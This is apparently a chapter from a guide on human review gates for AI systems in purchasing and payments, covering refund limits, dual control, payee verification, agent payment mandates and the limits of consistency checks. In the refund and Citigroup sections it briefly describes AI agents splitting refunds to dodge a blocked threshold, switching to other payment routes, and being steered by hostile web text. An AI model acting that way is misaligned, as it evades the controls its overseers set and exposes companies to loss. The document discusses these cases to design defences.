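Surati and colleagues note that Wilson's participants were not human resources professionals and judged isolated recommendations instead of running a whole recruitment process. Jobindex's recruiters, by contrast, could search a database for alternatives and see how candidates responded to their choices.

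The 90% is also a maximum and concerns race, while the Jobindex ratios are averages over 27 months and concern gender. Without AI, Wilson's participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates, so a biased recommendation could only make their choices less equal. At Jobindex, the recruiters' own searches were already unequal. When they chose from the AI list, their ratio fell between the AI's ratio and the one from their own searches, so the AI may have influenced them too.

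Professional experience alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Kaya and Bogers cite 2022 research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI. One professional interviewed by Surati and colleagues said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved.

The task may matter more. A Jobindex recruiter has to put together a list of candidates, while a person given a finished recommendation only has to agree with it. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both results. It also supports having the buyer choose the last two bids from six instead of approving a complete list of five.

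### When a ranking needs no gate

A ranking doesn't need a review gate if it only sets the order in which people work through a queue and they always finish the queue. Suppose a system sorts 60 payment queries by urgency each morning and clerks answer all of them by evening. A misplaced query waits a few extra hours, and the clerk who opens it can see the mistake.

This changes when the clerks can't keep up. If 60 queries arrive each day and the clerks have time for 50, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. When newer, more urgent queries always go first, the lowest-ranked ones may never be answered. The ranking then has a cutoff after the 50th place that nobody chose.

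The department could move any query that has waited three days to the front of the queue. The system would then no longer determine who never gets an answer, although the department would still need more clerks or fewer queries. The ranking of homeless households has the same problem, with more serious consequences. That ranking needs a human review gate because there isn't enough housing for everyone on the list, so a low position can mean never getting a home rather than waiting longer for one.

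The order also doesn't matter if everyone who meets a fixed standard gets the same thing, such as when the department invites every supplier with a valid certificate and a price below €50,000 to the next round. The buyer should check whether the system applied the standard correctly, especially to the suppliers it excluded.

Even when clerks always finish the queue, some messages can't wait. If a supplier writes on Thursday morning that its email account has been hacked, a clerk who reads the message that evening may be too late to stop the payment run. Fixed rules should send messages that mention fraud or a hacked account straight to a person, wherever the model ranks them.

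## Approving payments, refunds and other financial actions

A payment usually needs a review gate because the company may never get the money back. If a fraudster's account number replaces a supplier's in a payment run, the fraudster can withdraw the money long before the supplier complains.

Fraudsters also make the error rate harder to predict. Anyone who gets a false invoice approved collects the money, whereas nobody gains much from a delivery notice sent to the wrong queue. A system that made few payment errors in its first year could make many in its second if someone finds a kind of false invoice it always accepts.

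A single error can also affect all 400 of the department's monthly payments before anyone notices. If it adds $50 to each, the company overpays by $20,000 even though no single payment looks odd.

### Actions that commit money later

Some financial actions move no money when they happen, so a gate on the payment run comes too late to catch them.

| Action | When the company loses money | Why a payment check can miss it |
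|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank account | At the next payment run | The supplier, invoice and amount are all correct |
| Sign a purchase order | After delivery | The invoice matches the wrong order |
| Give a customer store credit | When the customer spends it | There is no payment to check |
| Raise a customer's credit limit | When the customer fails to pay | Goods leave the company, not money |
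| Raise an agent's spending limit | At its next large purchase | The purchase is within the new limit |

Suppose the department needs 1,000 boxes at $2 each and the AI system orders 10,000. The supplier delivers 10,000 boxes and sends an invoice for $20,000. Accounts software typically compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and here all three agree. Only the warehouse's original request would reveal the mistake, so a person has to compare the order with that request before the company signs.

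Anyone who can change a limit or the list of approvers can weaken every later check. Those settings need at least as strict a gate as the payments they control.

### Letting the AI propose but not release

In the purchasing department, the AI system can fill in a payment, but only the release program can send it. The same separation has to cover the supplier database and the order system, because an agent that can edit account numbers can redirect a payment without access to the bank. An agent with access to email, purchasing and payments could create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) identifies this concentration of authority as the biggest risk from finance agents, ahead of invented facts.

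An approval should state the payment's purpose, such as a particular invoice, as well as the supplier, account and amount, because many payments look alike. If a packaging supplier bills €4,800 every month, an approval that doesn't state the purpose could release the same payment twice. The program that releases payments should therefore accept each approval only once.

The approval should also expire. If a payment approved on Monday misses Thursday's run, the clerk should review it again before the following week's run, because the supplier may have cancelled the invoice in the meantime. Some approvals will expire for harmless reasons, and the clerk will spend a few minutes repeating the review.

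A manager who approves a whole payment file needs the same protection. Software can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. The release program calculates the code again just before sending the file, and stops if the new code differs from the approved file's code.

### Dual control when one party is an AI

Dual control is a rule that the party who prepares a transaction cannot also release it. It prevents a dishonest or careless person from making a payment alone, though two people who cooperate can still get around it.

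When an AI agent prepares payments, one person can both request and approve a payment while the log lists two parties. For example, a clerk might tell the agent to pay an invoice and then approve the payment it prepares. The software should record who instructed the agent and refuse that person's approval. It should also refuse approval from any administrator who can rewrite the agent's instructions.

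In a company with one bookkeeper, the owner could release payments through the bank's app. The bookkeeper and the agent would then count as one party and the owner as the other.

### Confirming a new or changed payee

A fraudster with access to a supplier's email account can reply to an existing conversation about an invoice and add a new bank account number. Because the sender's address, the invoice and the amount are all genuine, even a careful reviewer who examines only the email and the invoice will not detect the fraud.

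The clerk therefore has to confirm the change through a channel the fraudster probably doesn't control, by phoning a contact at the supplier on a number the department already had. That number shouldn't come from the email or be a recent addition to the supplier database. The clerk should ask the contact to read out the new account number, because a contact who hears it first may simply agree.

A test payment of €1 shows that the account exists but not whose it is. It helps only if the known contact confirms that the money arrived.

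If the department receives 100 changes a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost about $600 a month at $36 an hour. With an average payment of $12,000, the calls pay for themselves if they stop one diverted payment every 20 months. A fraudulent change may also divert several payments before anyone notices.

The AI system can open the task and find the old phone number, but a person should make the call, at least while the other party can persuade an agent to do something it shouldn't. New suppliers are harder to verify because the department has no earlier number. The clerk can look the company up in an official register and find its phone number independently, and the department can keep the first few payments small.

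### Setting a threshold

Small payments and refunds can often go out without individual approval. By the cost rule, review pays for itself once the amount at risk exceeds the review cost divided by the product of the error rate and the catch rate. With the invented figures, that threshold is $1.50 / (0.03 × 0.6), or about $83, for refunds and $5 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about $1,667, for supplier payments.

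These figures are only a starting point. The formula assumes that large and small refunds are equally likely to be wrong, but large ones may attract more fraud. It also raises the threshold when reviewers perform poorly, because poor review is worth less. If they stop only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the threshold rises to about $368. In that case, the department would do better to improve the review than to let larger refunds through.

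A manager might still set the approval threshold at $500 to keep the number of approvals down. An agent could then issue 19 refunds of $490 each, totaling $9,310, without human review. A dishonest customer might deliberately split a claim to stay under the threshold, but the agent could also split a refund itself. If the software blocks a $950 refund, an agent trying to finish its task might try two refunds of $475 instead.

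A cumulative limit counts earlier refunds as well as the current one. The table shows how much of the $9,310 would be paid out under each limit alone if all the refunds fall in the same month.

| How the 19 refunds arrive | $500 per refund | $1,000 per customer per month | $2,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, one day | $9,310 | $980 | $1,960 |
| 19 customers, one day | $9,310 | $9,310 | $1,960 |
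| One customer, 19 days | $9,310 | $980 | $9,310 |
| 19 customers, 19 days | $9,310 | $9,310 | $9,310 |

The department needs all three limits, but even together they miss the last pattern. A $5,000 monthly limit would stop it after ten refunds totaling $4,900. But the limit has to leave room for normal business, so a patient fraudster can stay below it. Only an audit of completed refunds is likely to find the pattern.

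The size of a cumulative limit should depend on how much the company can afford to lose before someone reviews the transactions. If a manager reads the refund list every evening, a daily limit of $2,000 caps the loss between reviews at roughly that amount. If nobody reads the list until Friday, the company could lose $10,000 over five days.

The way the software counts also matters:

- **Time:** A daily limit that resets at midnight lets $1,960 out at 11:50 p.m. and another $1,960 fifteen minutes later. Counting the past 24 hours avoids this.
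- **Identity:** One person can open several customer accounts. The limit should also group refunds by the card or bank account that receives them.
- **Simultaneous requests:** If $1,510 has gone out and two agents each request $490 at the same moment, both may see enough room under a $2,000 limit. The software has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.

A limit for each supplier can catch errors that a general threshold can't. If the packaging supplier has never billed more than €4,800, the department could hold any payment above three times that amount. A clerk would then see the payment if the model misread €4,800 as €48,000, even in a company where payments of €48,000 are common.

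The department can check for splitting by counting refunds on either side of the threshold. If there were 40 refunds between $450 and $500 last month and only three between $500 and $550, a person or system is probably keeping refunds under the threshold.

### Blocking duplicates and holding large payments

Paying an invoice twice is an easy mistake because each payment looks correct on its own. Software can reject a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number, but a model may read one copy as "INV-1043" and another as "1043". The check should ignore such differences in format and send near matches to a clerk. It can't reject every payment with the same supplier and amount, because that would block recurring payments such as monthly rent.

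Agents can also cause duplicate payments. If the bank accepts a payment but its confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may treat the payment as failed and try again, perhaps many times within a minute. To prevent this, the release program gives each payment a unique number, and the bank's system won't process the same number twice. The number must be tied to the invoice and stay the same on every retry, because the bank would treat a new number as a new payment.

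Large payments should wait even after someone approves them. The department could hold every approved payment above $50,000 until the next working day and tell the employee who ordered the goods, so that they have a chance to object. That employee knows whether the goods arrived, which the accounts clerk may not. If the employee doesn't reply, the payment goes ahead, so the delay can't replace the approval.

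Holding a payment may cause the company to miss a discount or annoy a supplier. A named manager could release an urgent payment early, but only after repeating the check on the account. Fraudsters often invent urgency, so a request to skip the hold is a reason to check the payment closely.

### Citibank's $900 million payment

Two mistakes at Citigroup show how approvals can fail and how a later check can limit the damage. Published accounts describe human and software errors rather than AI errors, but the approvers did the same job as someone who reviews an AI system's payments.

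In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them nearly $900 million. According to the law firm Choate (2022), the transfers included the full principal of the loan as well as the interest due.

Three people missed the error in Citibank's Revlon payment, according to the federal trial court's ruling of February 2021. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an account inside the bank by filling in three fields. The employee who entered the payment filled in only one. A second person checked the entry and a Citibank manager approved it, because all three believed that one field was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount.

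The bank had a form of dual control, but the approvers' judgments weren't independent because they all looked at the same settings and misunderstood them in the same way. A fourth approver who shared that misunderstanding would probably have agreed too. The approvers needed a plain statement of what the settings would do, such as "$900 million will leave the bank today".

A control total could have produced the same warning automatically. The employee would first write down how much should leave the bank, and software would compare that figure with the actual transfers, which in this case were more than 100 times the intended amount. The purchasing department could do the same by adding up the invoices separately and comparing the sum with the payment file just before release.

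Citibank found the error the day after it sent the money. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million. The trial court let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, holding that the debt wasn't yet due and that the unusual transfer should have alerted the lenders (Mayer Brown, 2022). Although Citibank knew who had the money, the mistake took 28 months to resolve. The bank had settled with all ten of the lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's case page for *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

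### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) describe the error in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, a Financial Times article based on an internal account of the event and information from people familiar with it.

Four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil triggered a check for possible sanctions violations. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee didn't delete them. A second person checked the transaction and also missed the error, and the bank processed it the next morning.

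A third employee caught the erroneous entry 90 minutes after it posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. The third employee succeeded partly because the balances showed the transaction's effect on the bank, whereas the first two employees had dealt with the transaction itself.

The error was also reversible because the bank had only moved a figure between two of its own ledger accounts. If the money had gone to an outside account, discovering the error after 90 minutes might have been too late. Citigroup said that its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank. In a statement quoted by Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion*, it also said that a payment of this size could not have been executed.

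Citigroup caught the $81 trillion error, but it might not have caught a smaller one. If the employee had left four extra zeros, the credit would have been $2.8 million. A large bank could pay that much, and the error might not have stood out in the balances. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before.

The backup screen shows a risk for companies that use AI agents. The ordinary payment route may have good limits and checks, but when it fails, someone finds another way to pay. An agent that can't use the release program might try a bank's website or a company card. The department should apply the same limits to every route, or hold the payment until a person fixes the ordinary route.

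Citigroup responded by promising to replace manual processes and automate controls. Automation would prevent typing errors like this one, which a maximum in the amount field would also have stopped. Someone would still need to compare the result with separate evidence, since the software in the Revlon case followed its settings exactly.

### How agents get authority to spend in 2026

Card companies and AI developers are now deciding how much of this approval to keep when an agent shops. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

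*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a review gate in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so the agent never has the real card number. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.

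OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). OpenAI and Visa had already announced plans in June for spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

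In September, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an AI agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout, and so decides whether a person must approve purchases.

Many shoppers don't seem ready to give up approving purchases. Sataua reports that only 7% of the fashion shoppers in a US and UK survey would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned the survey, and people may feel differently about buying printer paper than clothes.

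Businesses have more routine purchases to delegate. In *AI Agents Need Rules Before They Can Run Payments*, Swain (2026) recommends that finance agents work within fixed processes and that the company set the thresholds and approvals. Swain works for Bottomline, which sells payment software, but the advice matches the controls accounts departments already use.

### Signed mandates

A spending limit on a card controls how much an agent can spend but not what it buys. A mandate adds a signed record of what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for such records. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing to develop it.

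AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed basket, so neither mandate matches a basket with a different item or price.

The protocol works differently depending on whether the user is there to approve the purchase.

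| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant and payment companies check | The user's signature and the basket | Both signatures, and whether the purchase fits the user's limits |
| What can still go wrong | The user overlooks a mistake | A bad purchase fits the limits |

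Say an office manager wants up to $300 of printer paper by Friday and won't be available to approve the order. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the manager approves them on a trusted screen.
2. The signed mandate names the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use it.
3. The agent chooses the paper, and the merchant signs a record of the basket.
4. The agent signs a final mandate for that basket and sends it with the manager's original one.
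5. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits, then return receipts.

The protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. No language model may control the trusted screen, and fixed code must do all the checking. These rules matter in the first step because the agent writes the limits that the manager signs. If hostile text on a website causes the agent to request $3,000, the screen will show $3,000, and the manager can refuse.

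AP2 recommends that a mandate for an absent user expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Otherwise an agent could buy $300 of paper from each of five shops, and each shop would see a purchase within the limit. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as untrusted. A company should confirm that its payment provider also refuses a second use, since the provider can see payments to all five shops.

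The signed records can later show what each party saw and approved. Mastercard has a similar record called Verifiable Intent. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the cardholder's instructions, Mastercard pointed to the record but didn't name anyone. The law doesn't fully settle who bears such losses either.

### Approving the mandate instead of each purchase

Wagman argues that asking users to approve every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs this approval is only "a faster checkout button". In Wagman's view, the user should approve the instruction, and the agent should then carry it out.

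The cost rule supports this for small, routine purchases. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a month at $40 each and 3% are completely wasted. The expected loss is $240 a month, but approving every purchase at $1.50 per approval would cost $300, so the company would lose money even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Spending 20 minutes carefully reading one mandate would cost $12. The reviewer could also think about one decision instead of clicking through 200 prompts.

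The mandate works well here if it leaves little to decide. For example, "Buy 20 boxes of this paper for at most $8 each from either of these two suppliers" allows very few bad purchases. Ordinary software can check the product, price and supplier against the mandate, and the worst result is probably buying paper before anyone needs it.

A mandate is much weaker when the agent has to use judgement within the limit. In Wagman's example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget, the agent accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The price is within the budget, so a spending limit would not block the purchase. Business purchases can have the same problem. Fortune (2026) describes a planned Mastercard service in which a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch. The agent could stay within its budget but spend all of it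 on advertisements shown in the wrong city.

Wagman's solution is a richer mandate that includes the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept, and the conditions under which the agent must ask the user. One condition could be that the agent needs approval to buy anything nonrefundable. This would help, and a merchant's system can show whether a ticket is refundable.

Other preferences are harder to enforce. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits, but each one needs an exact method for checking it. "Within 500 metres of the conference centre" can meet that requirement, but "a convenient hotel" can't until someone defines "convenient". To write down every such preference, a user would first have to make most of the decisions.

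An agent can also serve someone else's interests without breaking the mandate. Wagman warns about platforms that earn money from merchants through fees, advertising or paid placement. If a hotel costs $700 and the agent books an equivalent one for $980 under a $1,000 limit, the user overpays by $280 even though the purchase passes every check. Constantin notes that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, but that could change. A company could audit a sample of purchases by comparing them with other prices available on the same day, which would show a pattern over time but wouldn't recover the $280.

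The purchasing department could give its agent a monthly mandate to buy paper, standard boxes and other items with a fixed specification. For a trade fair, the agent could compare flights and hotels and fill in the booking, then wait for the travelling employee to approve it, because the employee may know about commitments that are missing from the mandate, such as a meeting on Friday afternoon.

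## What consistency checks show and what they miss

A manager who finds the payment gate slow may propose removing it because the AI system extracts the same amount on every run and a second model's result matches. Consistency checks like these are attractive because they don't require anyone to work out the right answer first. They find some errors, but whether they can justify removing a gate depends on the errors they miss.

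### What each check can expose

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Answers that vary by chance | An error the model makes every time |
| Rewording the prompt | Answers that depend on the phrasing | An error that survives every phrasing |
| Asking several models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models share |
| Having the model review its own answer | Slips it recognises on a second look | Errors in its knowledge or in how it reads the document |
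| Asking about a claim and its opposite | Contradictory answers | A wrong answer that fits with the model's other answers |
| Format and arithmetic tests | Missing fields and totals that don't add up | Wrong figures that still add up |

The shuffle test for rankings works like rewording, because it changes the input without changing the facts.

Extracted invoice data can pass every check in the table and still be wrong. Suppose the packaging supplier is German and separates thousands with a point. Its invoice lists boxes at €3.000, pallets at €1.800 and a total of €4.800. The model reads the points as decimal points and extracts €3.00, €1.80 and €4.80. No field is missing, and the two lines add up to the total. The model will probably make the same mistake on the next run, and a second model may make it too.

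If the model had misread only the total, as €48,000, the arithmetic test would have caught it, because the lines would still have added up to €4,800. The test fails here because the same mistake affects all three figures. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order would expose the error, because the order is a separate record that the misreading did not affect.

### Why repeated runs miss a fixed error

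Let *q* be the probability that the model gets a particular item wrong on one run, and suppose it gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs. The probability that *r* runs don't all agree is then:

1 − *q*^*r* − (1 − *q*)^*r*

If a smudged digit leads the model to misread an amount 20% of the time, five runs will disagree 67% of the time, and a clerk can then check the invoice. If the model misreads the amount 98% of the time, they will disagree only 10% of the time, and if it misreads the amount every time, they will never disagree.

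Taking the most common answer has the same limit. With five runs, a majority vote cuts a 20% chance of error to about 6%. But if the model is wrong 60% of the time on an item, the vote raises the chance of error to 68%.

A developer can also make the runs agree without improving the answers. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each word. At zero, a model usually repeats itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to get reproducible answers from 15 recent models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. A repeat test under these conditions would have found little wrong with any of the models, though the study didn't measure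 consistency itself.

Repetition also tests only the repeated step. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes oral examinations in which an AI system questioned students about their programs and another model graded the transcripts. The researchers had the model grade 50 transcripts five more times. The correlation between repeated grades was 0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for 44 transcripts all five grades fell within five points of each other. But a second examination would have brought different questions and answers, so the researchers say they still don't know how reliable a single 16-minute examination is. Similarly, if the purchasing department repeats the extraction from one scan of an invoice, matching results don't show that the scan is accurate.

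### Self-agreement compared with the right answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. In a graduate course, 53 participants questioned three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They asked each question 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers. Half the work used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest used competition mathematics.

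On the science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its overall error rate was 52%, so it must have been wrong in about 65% of the remaining cases. Consistent answers were therefore only somewhat more likely to be correct.

GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper version, was less consistent than the larger model but slightly more accurate on the same questions. In its high-agreement cases, 36% of the answers were wrong. A company that chose between the two models by consistency would have picked the less accurate one.

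Many of the errors persisted however the prompt was written. For 28% of the science questions, every participant who tested the full-size model with their own prompts got a confidently wrong result. Some of these may be mistakes in the test, because a few of its official answers look doubtful. Half of a department's invoice amounts are also unlikely to be wrong, because reading an invoice is much easier than answering graduate physics questions.

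Ding also ran a small check on newer models from Anthropic, with 48 science questions and ten answers to each. When the models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong in 43% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%. Opus, the largest of the three, was the most consistent but was less accurate than Sonnet.

Self-review predicted correctness no better than agreement across repeated runs. On 50 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the probability that its own answer was true. These estimates had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance, but neither signal was strong enough to justify releasing a payment.

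The gap between repeatability and accuracy can be much wider when a model gives scores. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two models grade 300 short texts from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average scores of nine people. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.275, and it scored the texts 23 points too high on average. The nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the gap.

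The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, was less repeatable (92.3%) but closer to the human scores (0.340). The two models' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores. A manager who used Qwen to check the first model would have found moderate support for scores that people would have rejected.

Both models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The texts came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. The result shows how much repeatability and accuracy can differ, but current models should score much closer to people.

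### How current models fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One example asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models, including the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered each question six times.

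Accuracy fell when the researchers required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this fall is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. The stricter score is still more relevant for a department that processes thousands of similar items and needs nearly all of them to be right.

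The results also show how many errors repetition would miss. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and the chance that it was wrong on all four tries was 2.1%, so when it missed a question, it nearly always missed it on every try. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the test, the figures were 31.3% and 16.4%, so many of its errors appeared on some tries but not others. Some of the repeated failures may have been different wrong answers, which a comparison of runs would still flag. Even so, repeated runs seem least useful for the strongest model, because it makes few random errors.

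Rewording looks more promising. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that misreads one version of a document may therefore read a slightly different version correctly. But Kelly and colleagues' variants could have different right answers, so they needed an answer key to spot the failures. To spot them without one, a department would have to write variants that should all have the same answer.

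A second look might also catch some slips. In 132 cases, a model failed while following a simple text procedure, and in 42 of these it worked out the right result but then wrote a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The error rates therefore don't predict how often these models would mislabel an email, but they are a reason for caution with scanned invoices.

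### When several models share a mistake

Checking a model's answer with a second model is better than running the first model again only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options.

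The same study had models grade other models' answers. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own developer the most. A company that uses a developer's large model to check that developer's small model is likely to have this problem.

Shared judgments also matter across companies. The researchers simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random, ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, an applicant's chance of missing all 20 interviews would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some were probably poor candidates, but if the models wrongly ranked someone low, the next employer was unlikely to correct the mistake.

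These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that current ones still share mistakes. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The models gave 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined.

**Effective votes.** Statisticians can express this overlap as the number of independent opinions that a panel is worth. Let *k* be the number of models and φ the average correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The number of effective votes is then:

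*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of *k* correlated votes. Averaging *k* independent votes cuts the variance to 1/*k* of a single vote's. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* of a single vote's. The formula therefore gives *k* votes when φ is 0 and one vote when φ is 1.

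Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth:

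9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel.

Unanimity was still informative. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models' errors had been independent. A manager who treated nine matching answers as nine separate confirmations would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

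Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People also share mistakes, but Kohli estimates that ten human opinions were worth four to six independent votes. This comparison favours people because the right answer was determined by a majority of human opinions.

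**Two models and a contradiction test.** For two models, the overlap has an exact formula. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false invoices and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false invoices would get past both models. If the errors had a correlation of 0.25, about four times as many would get past both, or 2.1%.

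Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula and test a way of finding shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, but the check misses the error if both accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.

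The researchers tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. On three sets of reading tasks, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. The contradiction test could confirm only 2% to 11% as errors. On simple factual statements, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so the best current systems may well do better.

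Pairing models from different families again helped little. With one method, which reads a model's judgment from its internal activity, error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second version of the method it didn't fall at all. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

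### Robodebt, a rule that was consistently wrong

Software that follows a fixed rule applies it consistently, even when the rule is wrong. In mid-2015, the Australian government launched a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The scheme replaced manual investigation by staff with automated data matching.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry by the Australian regulator APRA, explains that the scheme relied on income averaging. A person's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had annual totals. The system spread the annual total evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

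Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person correctly reported no income for the last 13, but the system counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings and calculates a debt. Rerunning the calculation will repeat the error, and neither a second program that uses the same rule nor a clerk who checks only the division will catch it.

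Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error when it averaged wages over a quarter. In both cases, records from outside the calculation could have exposed the mistake. Payslips would have shown when the person earned the money.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each on average. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The New Daily (2023) reports the same numbers of people and says the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million.

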